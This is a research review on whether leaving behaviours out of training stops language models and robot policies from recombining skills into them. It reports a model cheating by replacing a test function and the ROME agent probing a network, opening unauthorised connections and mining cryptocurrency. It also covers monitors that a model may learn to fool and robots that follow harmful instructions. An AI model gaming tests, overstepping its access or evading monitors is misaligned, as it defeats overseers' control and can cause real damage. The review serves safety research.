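The type of training mattered as well. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers to the same two-function problems, it never got more than 2.6% of the three-function problems right. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) offer an explanation in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, based on a similar comparison. Their fine-tuned model produced many invalid shortcuts, while the model trained with reinforcement learning concentrated on valid steps that it could reuse.

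These results suggest that a model trained to combine harmless skills may also combine risky skills it knows separately, even if the developer leaves out every task that combines the risky ones. The ability to combine skills also carried over to a different kind of task. After practising combinations only on strings, a model that knew Countdown's basic operations reached 35% on harder Countdown problems.

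Developers also have a commercial reason to train on combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training only on separate skills may not prepare a model to combine them. It recommends that developers prioritise multi-step tasks with checkable results, such as using several software tools in sequence.

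### Isolated skills are necessary but not sufficient

Other experiments confirm that a model can have every part of a solution and still not learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problems, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning, yet in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. Kong and colleagues compared two kinds of further training on one model, each lasting 300 steps, by testing it on unseen combinations of four string functions. The model scored 4.8% before this training, 14.8% after practice on single functions, and 42.6% after practice on combinations of three.

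Training before reinforcement learning also affected the results. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of the supervised examples but kept them in reinforcement learning, final accuracy on unseen three-function combinations was 36%, compared with 55% when the supervised examples included them. Excluding a skill from earlier training can therefore reduce later performance, even if reinforcement learning supplies that skill. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise found that a small Llama model reached 36.9% on zero-shot problems if it learned the separate skills before reinforcement learning, compared with 10.5% if it was fine-tuned directly on combined examples.

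*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with Yuan and colleagues'. Its models had learned the separate skills and were then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Only the models that had seen some two-part examples beforehand improved, and they improved a lot.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes an explanation for such conflicts. It distinguishes two properties of a model before reinforcement learning: whether the model can carry out each part of the task when told to, and whether it ever produces a complete correct solution within the number of attempts that training allows. Reward can make a complete solution common if the model sometimes produces one. If the model can do the parts but never produces the whole, no attempt earns a reward, so there is nothing to reinforce.

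Qu tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each test problem required two to four steps, including at least one F and one G. The table shows how often three small models solved these problems after different kinds of preparation.

| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | Qwen3, after | Gemma 3, after | Qwen2.5, after |
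|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.1–0.5% | 17% | 23% | 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 5–55% | 45% | 98% | 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 19–96% | 99% | 99% | 87% |

The models in the third row could perform F and G almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning because their earlier training data had no examples that combined the two. With a hundred such examples, they did learn, so leaking even a few complete solutions into the training data could make exclusion much less effective.

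Gemma learned the combination without any examples of it. Qu found that before training, with 64 tries at each problem, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once and none of the 150 test problems. A test can therefore miss an excluded behaviour that later appears during training. If a model succeeds once in 20,000 attempts, a test with 9,600 attempts has a 62% chance of finding no success, while a training run with 128,000 attempts is almost certain to include one.

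Testing a model for each part separately can also lead a developer to conclude wrongly that it lacks one. The models in the second row had seen G only inside combined examples, and they nearly always failed when asked to perform G alone. But they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and reward made those solutions more common.

Qu's models and tasks are very small, and the study does not show that measuring the parts predicts more than measuring complete solutions does. But the explanation fits the larger pattern. *Select and Improve* started with problems of three to five parts, which a model is less likely to solve completely by chance than Yuan and colleagues' two-part problems.

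### New procedures or old ones made common?

If reinforcement learning only amplified what a model already did, a developer could look for dangerous behaviour by sampling the model many times beforehand. Some results support this view. Fu and Liu found that reinforcement learning raised one model's accuracy on SCAN's length test from 12% to 18–23%, depending on the reward, but most of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning disappeared when each model had several attempts. The right answer was already among the likely ones, and reinforcement learning made it the most likely.

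Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small transformer to simplify strings of symbols by fixed rules, so they knew all its training data and could check every step it took. Reinforcement learning first made the single steps more reliable. Then the model began to merge several steps into one and reused these merged steps on new problems, including some that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. In a separate test on simplifying logic circuits, a Qwen model after reinforcement learning found valid short solutions in 16 attempts that the original model rarely found in 1,024.

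A model can therefore become able to produce a behaviour during training even if it could not at the start. However, the merged steps emerged only if the model had already learned in pretraining to use the single steps as parts of a procedure.

Reinforcement learning has also failed to assemble some behaviours. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write physical simulations. Its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70% on unseen combinations, such as a box that both rotates and moves, but stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively new idea, such as finding a perfectly periodic motion. The paper suggests that the combinations were easier because a program can merge two modules. Many unwanted behaviours, such as combining two ordinary software operations in a forbidden way, are probably more like these combinations than like the problems that required a new idea.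 These were small models, however, and the 2026 proofs in mathematics show that current systems can find new ideas too.

### Cheating on programming tests

One experiment tracked an unwanted behaviour that was almost absent at first. Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems and rewarded it for programs that passed a set of tests. They deliberately left a loophole that let a program replace the function that ran the tests with one of its own. The prompt named the function but did not tell the model that it could be replaced.

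Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers, which is about one attempt every four training steps at a minimum of 256 answers per step. It discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training at step 200, it cheated in about 79% of its answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the test function anyway. A model trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never cheated.

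This cheating needed only ordinary programming skills, and nobody had given the model examples of it during reinforcement learning. But the researchers had not filtered the pretraining data, which may well have described similar tricks, so the experiment doesn't show that the model invented the behaviour from permitted parts. It does show that developers can't rely on a behaviour staying rare just because it was very rare before reinforcement learning. A filter that cut the initial rate from 1% to 0.09% would have looked successful but made little difference by step 200.

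### Security violations in the training of ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes an unplanned case. ROME learned to carry out software tasks by running commands and programs over many steps. During training, a firewall at Alibaba Cloud reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team at first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but when they compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the agent's own actions had caused the alerts.

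*Let It Flow* describes an agent that tried to reach parts of the internal network, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used some of the team's computing capacity to mine cryptocurrency. According to the paper, the agent was not prompted to do any of this and its tasks did not require it. The paper calls these actions side effects of letting an agent use tools freely under reinforcement learning.

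This is worrying, but it is weak evidence about recomposition. The team does not report searching the training data for similar actions, and ROME had trained on a vast amount of text about programming and system administration, where such actions are not unusual. The team also does not compare the agent with the model before reinforcement learning, or establish that the actions helped it earn rewards. The agent may have assembled them from general skills or repeated something it had read. Either way, removing such actions only from the reinforcement learning tasks would not have prevented them, because the tasks never contained them.

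### Would a capable system rebuild what a developer blocks?

Two theoretical arguments predict that blocking particular behaviours will fail against a capable system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a problem called the "nearest unblocked strategy". If a system looks for the plan that best achieves its goal, and its developers forbid that plan because it is harmful, the system picks the best remaining plan. This is likely to be very similar to the forbidden one, because whatever made that plan effective also makes similar plans effective. If the developers forbid the new plan as well, the system just picks another similar one.

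Yudkowsky's argument is about rules and penalties, but it applies more strongly to data exclusion, because removing examples of a forbidden plan doesn't reduce the reward for carrying it out, as a penalty would.

The argument depends on how good the honest alternative is. A system will choose a harmless plan if that is the best one left, and in the programming experiment the model could also earn the full reward by solving the problem. The pressure to find another way to cheat should be strongest on tasks the model can't do honestly.

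In "Deep Deceptiveness", a 2023 essay, Nate Soares of the same institute considers a system trained to drop any line of thought that it recognises as deceptive. The system still has general methods for solving problems. For example, it may restate a practical problem in abstract terms, solve the abstract version and turn the solution back into actions. If deceiving its operators would help, the solution may amount to deception even though no step towards it looked deceptive. Soares argues that the usefulness of deception is a fact about the world, which a good problem-solver can discover in many ways, so there is no separate deceptive part for a developer to remove.

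The experiments support part of this. Yuan and colleagues' model applied its skill at combining functions to ones it had never combined, and Abdulsalam and colleagues' model built procedures it had hardly ever produced. But two of Qu's three models never assembled two operations they had mastered, even though this was the only way to earn a reward. General skills do not guarantee that a system will find a given combination, but they make it more likely as the system improves. Both arguments are about systems far more capable than these.

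Soares's story also assumes that the training against deception affects only thoughts the system recognises as deceptive at the time. A system that checked its finished plan for deception might still reject it. None of these experiments tested that possibility. The programming study measured cheating on a task with one known loophole, which is much simpler than deceiving an operator.

### Monitoring and correcting the reward

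A developer can respond to both arguments by watching what the model does during training and changing what it is rewarded for. The researchers who built the programming loophole tried two methods. In screening, which applies data exclusion to the model's own attempts, they discarded answers that a monitor identified as cheating, so that the model did not learn from them. With a penalty, they kept these answers but lowered their reward.

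The penalty and screening both worked well when the monitor made no mistakes. Cheating stayed at about 0% with a penalty and reached 0.9% with screening, and both models programmed better than the one trained without a loophole. Yet even with a perfect screen, cheating rose slowly in some runs, probably because the screen passed answers that solved the problem but also replaced the test function. Rewarding those answers made replacing the test function more common, and doing so counts as cheating whenever the program is wrong. Training on screened answers had a similar effect in the earlier experiment on cheating learned from honest transcripts.

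Penalties also worked better when the monitor made mistakes, though not always. When the monitor was a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity, cheating stayed at 0% with a penalty, even though the classifier was right only about 80% of the time. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating averaged 15% because it took over in one run. The researchers suggest that the classifier may have done better because it detected an early sign of cheating, such as planning it.

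The third monitor was another language model that read the answers. Its accuracy fell to about 50% during training because it flagged many honest answers, but it caught most of the cheating. Penalties based on its judgements still gave some protection, whereas cheating emerged in two of three runs with screening. Under both methods, the false alarms left the model noticeably worse at programming.

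In runs where cheating became dominant, the monitor's accuracy dropped by about 16 percentage points. The model may have learned to write answers that the monitor misjudged, as one would expect if Yudkowsky's argument is right, but there were too few runs to be sure.

A penalty can correct only what a monitor detects. In the programming study, the researchers knew the loophole in advance and could check every answer against the real tests. ROME committed its violations while working, through actions that were not part of the task, so a monitor that checked only the finished work would have missed them. The team discovered them because a firewall was monitoring the network.

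## Do robot policies combine skills into tasks they were never shown?

Robots have to combine movements, and their training data covers far fewer combinations than the data for the models in the last section, which combined operations on numbers and strings, because people have to record most of the robot examples one at a time. A large policy trained on very varied recordings has begun to carry out tasks that nobody deliberately taught it. Policies fine-tuned on a small set of fixed combinations fail at nearly every new one, but researchers have made the same policies succeed without recording any new demonstrations.

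### Learning from demonstrations and instructions

In a typical demonstration, a person operates the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the person's commands. Behavioural cloning then trains a policy to predict the commands from the images and joint positions. Current policies usually predict a short stretch of movement at a time. For example, π0.7, which the US company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, predicts 50 steps, carries out the first 15 or 25, and then predicts again from new images. On most of its robots, which take 50 steps a second, it makes a new prediction two or three times a second.

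A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes a written instruction. Developers start from a model that has already learned from the web to connect pictures with text, and train it further on robot recordings with labels such as "fold the towel". Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the approach to RT-2, a model that Google announced in July 2023. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7*, training makes the average of this quantity as large as possible:

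log π(a | o, C)

Here a is the next stretch of recorded movement, o is what the robot has recently observed, and C is the instruction and any other context. The policy π scores well if it reproduces the movement, whether or not it uses the instruction.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can learn the parts of a task from both web data and robot recordings. For example, it may learn from web pictures what an air fryer looks like, and from robot recordings how to pull out a drawer. Leaving air fryers out of the robot demonstrations doesn't remove either ability.

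### Joining pieces of separate recordings

Some robots learn by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of scored recordings and collects no new ones. It can join the start of one recording to the end of another, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one recording goes from a bedroom through a hallway to a locked door and earns 0. Another goes from a kitchen through the same hallway to the exit and earns 1. No recording goes from the bedroom to the exit. Value learning gives each move a value Q by the rule

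Q(move) = reward + γ × Q(best next move)

where γ is a discount for delay, say 0.9. The move from the hallway to the exit is worth 1. The move from the bedroom to the hallway is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, although the only recording that contains it ended at a locked door. A policy that always picks the most valuable move will walk from the bedroom to the exit.

Methods that imitate whole recordings lack this rule. One of them, Decision Transformer, learns to continue recordings that reached a given score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it may not reliably produce a combination that no recording contains. In *QHyer* (2026), Decision Transformer went towards the wrong corner of a simulated maze, whereas value learning made it possible to join segments from different recordings. If the policy takes a goal as input, a developer can also pair the start of one recording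 with the goal of another. But in most randomly chosen pairs, the goal can't be reached from the start, according to *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025).

The hallway example assumes that both recordings pass through exactly the same place. Real recordings almost never do, so the network has to treat similar situations as the same. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues studied this in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), using agents that moved boxes around a grid and gathered their own experience. In one task, the agents practised with some boxes already in place and then had to move all of them. Methods that learn only from the results of whole attempts, which are not expected to stitch, did almost as well as value learning. Using a larger network mattered more than the choice of method.

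In a harder task, the agents practised moving boxes to a neighbouring quarter of the board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite one. Performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. An agent might move one box ahead while the others were still behind, creating an arrangement it had never met during practice. Learning both halves of a route is therefore not always enough to complete the whole route.

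Stitching also works with real robots. Ren, Hou and Song (2026), in *NEEDLEWORK*, give the example of two laundry recordings, one with well-folded sleeves and a clumsy bottom fold, the other with the reverse. In their method, one network proposes movements that lead from a moment in one recording to a moment in another. A second network predicts whether these movements would arrive, and after how many steps. If the first recording has n steps left, the second has m left and the bridge between them takes ℓ, the bridge saves

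n − (ℓ + m)

steps. The method keeps a bridge between two successful recordings only if this number is positive, and then trains an ordinary imitation policy on the original recordings and the bridges together. Success was 24 percentage points higher than with the best competing method on sweater folding and 18 points higher on dish racking, with 50 trials of each.

Bridges can also connect a failed attempt to a successful ending. If a developer deletes only the successful recordings of an unwanted task, the failed ones may still contain usable pieces. But Ren and colleagues improved tasks already in their recordings, so their result does not show that stitching can produce a new task.

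### π0.7 and the air fryer

Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, failed attempts, recordings of earlier models at work, videos of people doing tasks, and web data. Imitating all of this equally would have taught the policy bad habits, so they labelled recordings with their speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. A second model can add generated pictures of how the scene should look after the next step.

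*π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's post announcing the model of that name, describes a robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, although the company had collected no demonstrations of cooking with one. The robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it aloud, one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained another model on the coaching sessions to give these instructions. With this model's help, the robot did the task about as well as it had with a human coach, and nobody had recorded any new movements.

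The coach gave π0.7 the plan, and π0.7 produced the movements to carry it out. A user can similarly restore a removed concept by describing it in a prompt.

Physical Intelligence also searched at length for where the robot had learned about air fryers. It found two of its own recordings in which a robot closes one, and some related data in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company considers these quite different from the sweet potato task. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. In the DROID clip, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task with a different object.

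The air fryer example is therefore weaker evidence of recomposition than it first appears. If Physical Intelligence had been trying to exclude the task, the DROID clip would count as leakage. This kind of leakage is realistic, because the company had not set out to collect air fryer data and found the clip only after seeing the robot's behaviour.

### Other tests of π0.7

The shirt-folding test combined a familiar task with an unfamiliar robot. Ai and colleagues had recorded folding mainly on small, light arms, and never on the pair of much heavier industrial arms used in the test. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts. Ten experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice at steering robots but had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. π0.7 also changed its technique, so it was not simply replaying recorded movements. People steering the small robot often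 tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms.

Leakage is less of a problem for this result, because it is easier to check which robot made a recording than to check everything that happens in it. The result also shows that deleting a task's demonstrations from one robot's data may do little to stop that robot from performing the task if another robot's data still includes demonstrations of it.

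In two other tests, π0.7 had to do the opposite of what its data showed. Robots in the recordings put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, but π0.7 could follow an instruction to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the company had collected data only for moving it from fridge to microwave. It needed the generated pictures for the food task. Earlier models struggled with both tasks because they tended to repeat what they had seen in similar scenes. Being able to go against the data is useful, but it could also allow a robot to follow a harmful instruction.

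π0.7 also managed some short new tasks without coaching, such as wiping headphones with a cloth and scooping rice into a cooker. Overall, its success rate was 60–80% on unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks.

To see how much this depended on variety in the data, Ai and colleagues trained one version without the 20% of their robot data with the most diverse tasks and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data. On several of the short new tasks, the version without the diverse data did substantially worse than both the other version and the full model. Variety therefore mattered more than quantity, as it did in the vision experiments described earlier. However, the diverse data was probably also the most likely to contain something close to the test tasks, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from weaker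 recomposition and how much from removing similar examples.

Ai and colleagues admit that they cannot tell for certain which tasks were in the training data, because a related skill may appear under a different label or as an incidental part of another task. They argue that "remixing" such skills is the essence of compositional generalization, and that the practical result is similar whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination of familiar parts. This is reasonable for someone who only wants the robot to do the job, but where the behaviour came from matters to a developer who wants to exclude a task. A better search of the data can remove near-copies of the task, but not skills that many permitted tasks need.

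The same uncertainty affects newer models. Li Yuan's Chinese news article *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (2026) describes GEN-1.5, a model Generalist released in August 2026. Researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana flat against the table and swept with it. When given a dustpan, the robot pushed the blocks onto it with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Nobody had taught it to use either object for this task. But the previous model's training data already exceeded 500,000 hours, so GEN-1.5's data could easily include someone sweeping with a dustpan.

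GEN-1.5 can also copy a new task from a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without any change to its weights. A demonstration in the prompt can therefore supply a behaviour that was left out of training, just as a document can supply missing information. Generalist compares the demonstration to a reminder of something the model can almost do already.

### Near-total failure on new pairings

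Other VLAs have done very badly on much simpler combinations. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, built 20 new tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. For example, a policy that has learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and the bowl on top of the cabinet is asked to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. The robot has learned to reach both places, but no demonstration connects them.

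In *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*, Peng, Lu and Peng (2026) compared several policies on this benchmark. The new tasks come in two sets of ten, named Spatial and Goal after groups of LIBERO's original tasks. The table shows success rates.

| Policy | Trained tasks, Spatial | Trained tasks, Goal | New combinations, Spatial | New combinations, Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
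| π0 | 96.8% | 98.8% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| π0.5 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 35.5% | 46.6% |
| GR00T-N1 | 94.1% | 98.3% | 17.9% | 24.1% |
| UniVLA | 96.5% | 95.6% | 11.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

π0 and π0.5 are earlier models from Physical Intelligence. A developer who saw only the top row might conclude that leaving out a combination is enough to prevent it.

These results do not directly contradict those for π0.7, because the tasks, robots and training data all differ. The policies in the table were fine-tuned on LIBERO, where each object usually goes to the same place, whereas Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on a huge and varied collection of data. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *AC-VLA* that the performance gap between trained and new tasks might become negligible if the training data covered most pairings of objects and destinations. Most pairings would then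 no longer be new, however.

### Visual shortcuts

The likely cause of these failures is that the policies learned to act on what they saw and paid too little attention to the instruction. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, built a test that makes the problem easy to see. A robot has to put one of four coloured cubes on one of four coloured plates, which gives 16 combinations. The demonstrations cover only the four in which the colours match. Two rules fit them equally well:

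- Put the cube on the plate that the instruction names.
- Put the cube on the plate of the same colour as the cube.

The demonstrations cover only the diagonal of a four-by-four table of combinations, the arrangement that earlier left an additive model's other predictions undetermined. Both rules give the same movements in every demonstration, so the first rule cannot get a better training score, but they disagree on all 12 remaining combinations. After standard fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded every time on the four demonstrated combinations but only 8.4% of the time on the others. Told to put a blue cube on a green plate with a real robot, it picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate.

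Li found a similar shortcut based on location. When told to pick up an object, the policies moved to where it had been in the demonstrations, even if it was somewhere else. The policies seemed to associate the object's name with a place rather than with the object.

*AC-VLA* examines which inputs π0.5 relies on. Without images from the robot's wrist camera, the model's success on trained LIBERO tasks fell from over 90% to below 3%. That alone is weak evidence of a shortcut, since the robot may simply need a close view to grasp things. The model's attention maps are stronger evidence. When told to put the cream cheese on the stove, the model picked it up correctly but then attended to the bowl, where the cream cheese had gone in training.

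An experiment supports this explanation. The researchers hid the wrist camera's images during the placing part of training, so the policy had to find the destination with the other camera. Success on new combinations rose from 35.5% to 47.3% on the Spatial tasks and from 46.6% to 67.0% on the Goal tasks, with almost no loss on trained ones. When they also trained the policy on separate pieces of the demonstrations, each with its own short instruction, success reached 64.2% and 73.3%. On a real robot, the full method raised success on two new combinations from 35% to 82.5%. All the demonstrations came from the original tasks.

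### Finding the missing combinations inside the policy

Li showed that π0 already had the skills by changing the model's internal activity as it ran. Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations of each trained task, recorded its activity at the words of the instruction, and averaged the recordings for each task. This average, T, acts as a stored version of the task. With a blank instruction, π0 completed 16–28% of the trained tasks, depending on the task group. Adding the task's T to its activity raised this to 81–94%.

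To combine two tasks, Li used both stored versions. Let h be the model's normal activity at the instruction, and let α rise from 0 to 1 as the robot works. The changed activity is

h_new = h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

At the start, α is 0, so the method adds T₁ and subtracts T₂, which pushes the model towards the first task. Halfway through, the method changes nothing. At the end, α is 1, and it pushes the model entirely towards the second task. With T₁ from "put the cream cheese in the bowl" and T₂ from "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", the robot picks up the cream cheese and takes it to the cabinet.

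This raised π0's success on the 20 new tasks from 9% to 83%. Peng and colleagues report increases from 2% to 81% on one set of tasks and from 16% to 85% on the other. Because the method used no further training or new demonstrations, π0 must already have learned the movements, but it failed to combine them by itself. Li chose which two tasks to combine and how quickly to switch between them, and had to make one switch earlier because a bottle stood close to the bowl.

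Peng, Lu and Peng then used Li's method to make training data. They had the policy carry out the new tasks in simulation, kept about 30 to 40 successful attempts at each, and wrote matching instructions by recombining the old ones. After training on these attempts as well as the original data, π0 reached 85.9% and 90.5% on the new tasks without any intervention in its internal activity, and π0.5 reached 88.2% and 95.6%.

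The recomposition happened when the original policy produced the attempts. The finished policy had been trained on these tasks, so its scores don't measure recomposition. This is a serious problem for exclusion, because a policy that was never shown a task can produce the demonstrations used to teach that task. A simulator only has to detect success, much as a scoring rule does in reinforcement learning.

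### Changing the instruction but not the picture

Yang and colleagues repaired their policies without producing any attempts at the new combinations. Their method, CRAFT, pairs an image from a demonstration with a new instruction. For example, the image shows a robot about to pick up a yellow cube, and the new instruction asks for a green one. No recording shows the right movement for that image, but some show a robot picking up a green cube. CRAFT takes the model's internal representation of the skill now needed and trains that representation to produce the correct movement in one of those recordings. The model therefore has to use the instruction to decide which skill comes next.

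The table shows success on combinations that the demonstrations left out. The three-step task adds pressing a coloured button.

| Policy | Two steps, standard training | Two steps, CRAFT | Three steps, standard training | Three steps, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.4% | 84.2% | 0.7% | 62.6% |
| π0 | 2.8% | 64.3% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.1% | 72.1% | 1.1% | 31.9% |

On a real robot, π0.5 with CRAFT succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at new combinations, compared with 9 of 60 after standard training. Each version succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at familiar combinations.

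The diagonal demonstrations still did not determine which of the two rules was right. CRAFT resolved this by assuming that the instruction determines what the robot should do. A developer therefore can't rely on ambiguous training data to prevent a combination, because a different training method may resolve the ambiguity. Longer combinations remained harder, however, and CRAFT assumes that the steps always come in the same order and that every step appears in the demonstrations.

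How a developer fine-tunes a policy can also matter. Yang and colleagues trained π0.5 on the same demonstrations in two ways. Its success rate on new two-step combinations was 46.3% when they updated only a small set of added weights in its vision-language part, and 8.4% when they updated that whole part. Updating only the added weights did not help the other two policies much.

### Right skill, wrong place

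Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, separate two reasons why a robot might fail at a step. They write its chance of success as

P(success) = β × γ

where β is the chance that it approaches the right object or destination, and γ is the chance that it then completes the step. A low overall score could come from either factor. To tell them apart, they moved the robot's gripper to a suitable position near the right object and let π0.5 continue alone. Across eight new combinations, it grasped the object 95.8% of the time, compared with 64.5% without this help. If γ was the same in both cases, β had been about 0.645/0.958, or 67%. Nearly all the failures to grasp came from going to the wrong place or approaching badly.

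The full method, ReGuide, corrects the policy's movements as it runs, without changing its weights. If the policy is heading towards the wrong object or making no progress, ReGuide moves the gripper to a position like those in the demonstrations, then returns control to the policy. It also limits some later movements and can help release an object. In simulation, ReGuide raised π0.5's success on changed tasks from 39.0% to 94.5% when the simulator supplied exact object positions. When ReGuide had to locate the objects with cameras, success was 87.5%. On a real robot, success rose from 15% to 90% in trials that included some unfamiliar objects.

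Success depended heavily on the policy's own skill, although the policy needed ReGuide's help to use that skill on the right object. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the policy's movements after the first handover with a fixed routine that lowered and closed the gripper, success in simulation fell from 94.5% to 38.1%.

### How much a failure proves

Near-total failure on new combinations is weak evidence that a policy cannot perform them, as with the small language networks described earlier. Adjusting π0's internal activity raised its score from 2% to 81% while leaving its skills almost unchanged.

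Someone has to apply these repairs deliberately. Li's method requires access to the model's internal activity, and CRAFT requires further training. ReGuide does not change the model, but it needs the positions of objects and information from the demonstrations. A policy that ignores half of its instruction is less likely to carry out an excluded task when an ordinary user asks for it. But anyone who can modify the policy or control the robot it runs on may be able to remove that protection without any demonstrations of the task.

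A failure is stronger evidence of a missing skill when the policy still cannot perform a step after someone has brought the robot to the right place. Zhang and colleagues found such a case with a moka pot, a small stovetop coffee maker. With ReGuide's help, π0.5 succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, while OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 each succeeded in only 2 of 50. Those two policies probably lacked the skill to handle the pot, which guidance to the right place could not supply.

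## Can harmful robot actions be prevented by leaving them out of demonstrations?

Most physical harm takes no special skill, although a robot that can't handle a particular object, such as a moka pot, can't do much harm with it. The motion is usually one the robot needs for ordinary work, and the harm comes from the object, place or person involved. In the closest test so far, a robot fine-tuned only on safe demonstrations carried out harmful instructions almost as often as safe ones. Adding examples of refusal worked far better than leaving out the harmful tasks.

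### Watering a plant or a power strip

Suppose a household robot learns to pour from demonstrations of watering plants and filling cups. Its developer doesn't want it to pour water onto a live power strip, so no demonstration shows this. The robot still learns to pick up a jug, move it over a target and tilt it. It also learns to find the object that an instruction names, and it has probably learned from web pictures what a power strip looks like. These are all the skills it needs to follow the instruction "Pour the water onto the power strip".

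If the demonstrations leave out not only pouring water on a power strip but also the parts of that action, the robot can't water plants or make tea, and it may not recognise a power strip it should keep dry.

The excluded combination is not always harmful. Water is much less dangerous on an unplugged power strip than on a live one, but the two may look the same to the robot's camera, and a filter that judges a recording by its images and instruction would then have to treat them alike. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of a robot that tilts a kettle in the same way whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Whether an action is appropriate can also depend on the robot's job. In an example from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be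 right for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

### Rules for whole sets of combinations

Gavenski and colleagues warn of harmful recombination and propose "behavioural contracts" as a safeguard. These would guarantee that certain skills are safe in any combination. For example, to prove that no mix of moving around and grasping causes a collision, a developer would have to reason about how the skills combine, because nobody could check every possible path. In the pouring example, 20 containers and 50 targets make 1,000 pairs. A single rule against pouring liquid over anything electrical covers every pair of that kind, including those the developer never thought of, provided the robot can tell what is electrical.

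Gavenski and colleagues also suggest measuring how far a situation can differ from training before a robot starts to fail. They describe each situation as a list of properties and count the deletions and insertions needed to turn one list into another. Changing (water, plant) to (water, bucket) takes one deletion and one insertion, a distance of 2, and so does changing it to (water, power strip). If success depended only on this distance, a robot adaptable enough to fill the bucket could also soak the power strip.

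The warning and the proposal are only arguments. Gavenski and colleagues did not run an experiment or construct such a contract.

### A robot fine-tuned only on safe tasks

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of tasks, one safe and one harmful, that require similar motions. In one pair, a robot puts a power bank either on a tray or on a stove. They fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks and left out all harmful instructions and recordings. In simulation, success on both the safe and the harmful tasks rose during training. By the end, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the harmful ones.

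The researchers then ran π0 on a real robot arm, with 100 trials for each instruction. They used an unlit cigarette, a disconnected power strip, and a soft mannequin as the baby. The table shows how often the robot completed each task after fine-tuning on safe demonstrations only, and after fine-tuning that also included examples of refusal.

| Task | Safe version, safe-only training | Harmful version, safe-only training | Safe version, with refusals | Harmful version, with refusals |
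|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

After training on only safe demonstrations, the robot completed harmful tasks 86% as often as safe ones. A robot can also fail by dropping something, so the gap is weak evidence that it was avoiding harm. For this reason, the researchers used simulation to record how often the robot got to the point where it was about to complete the task. On the outlet task, the π0 model reached that point in 80% of harmful attempts and 78% of safe ones.

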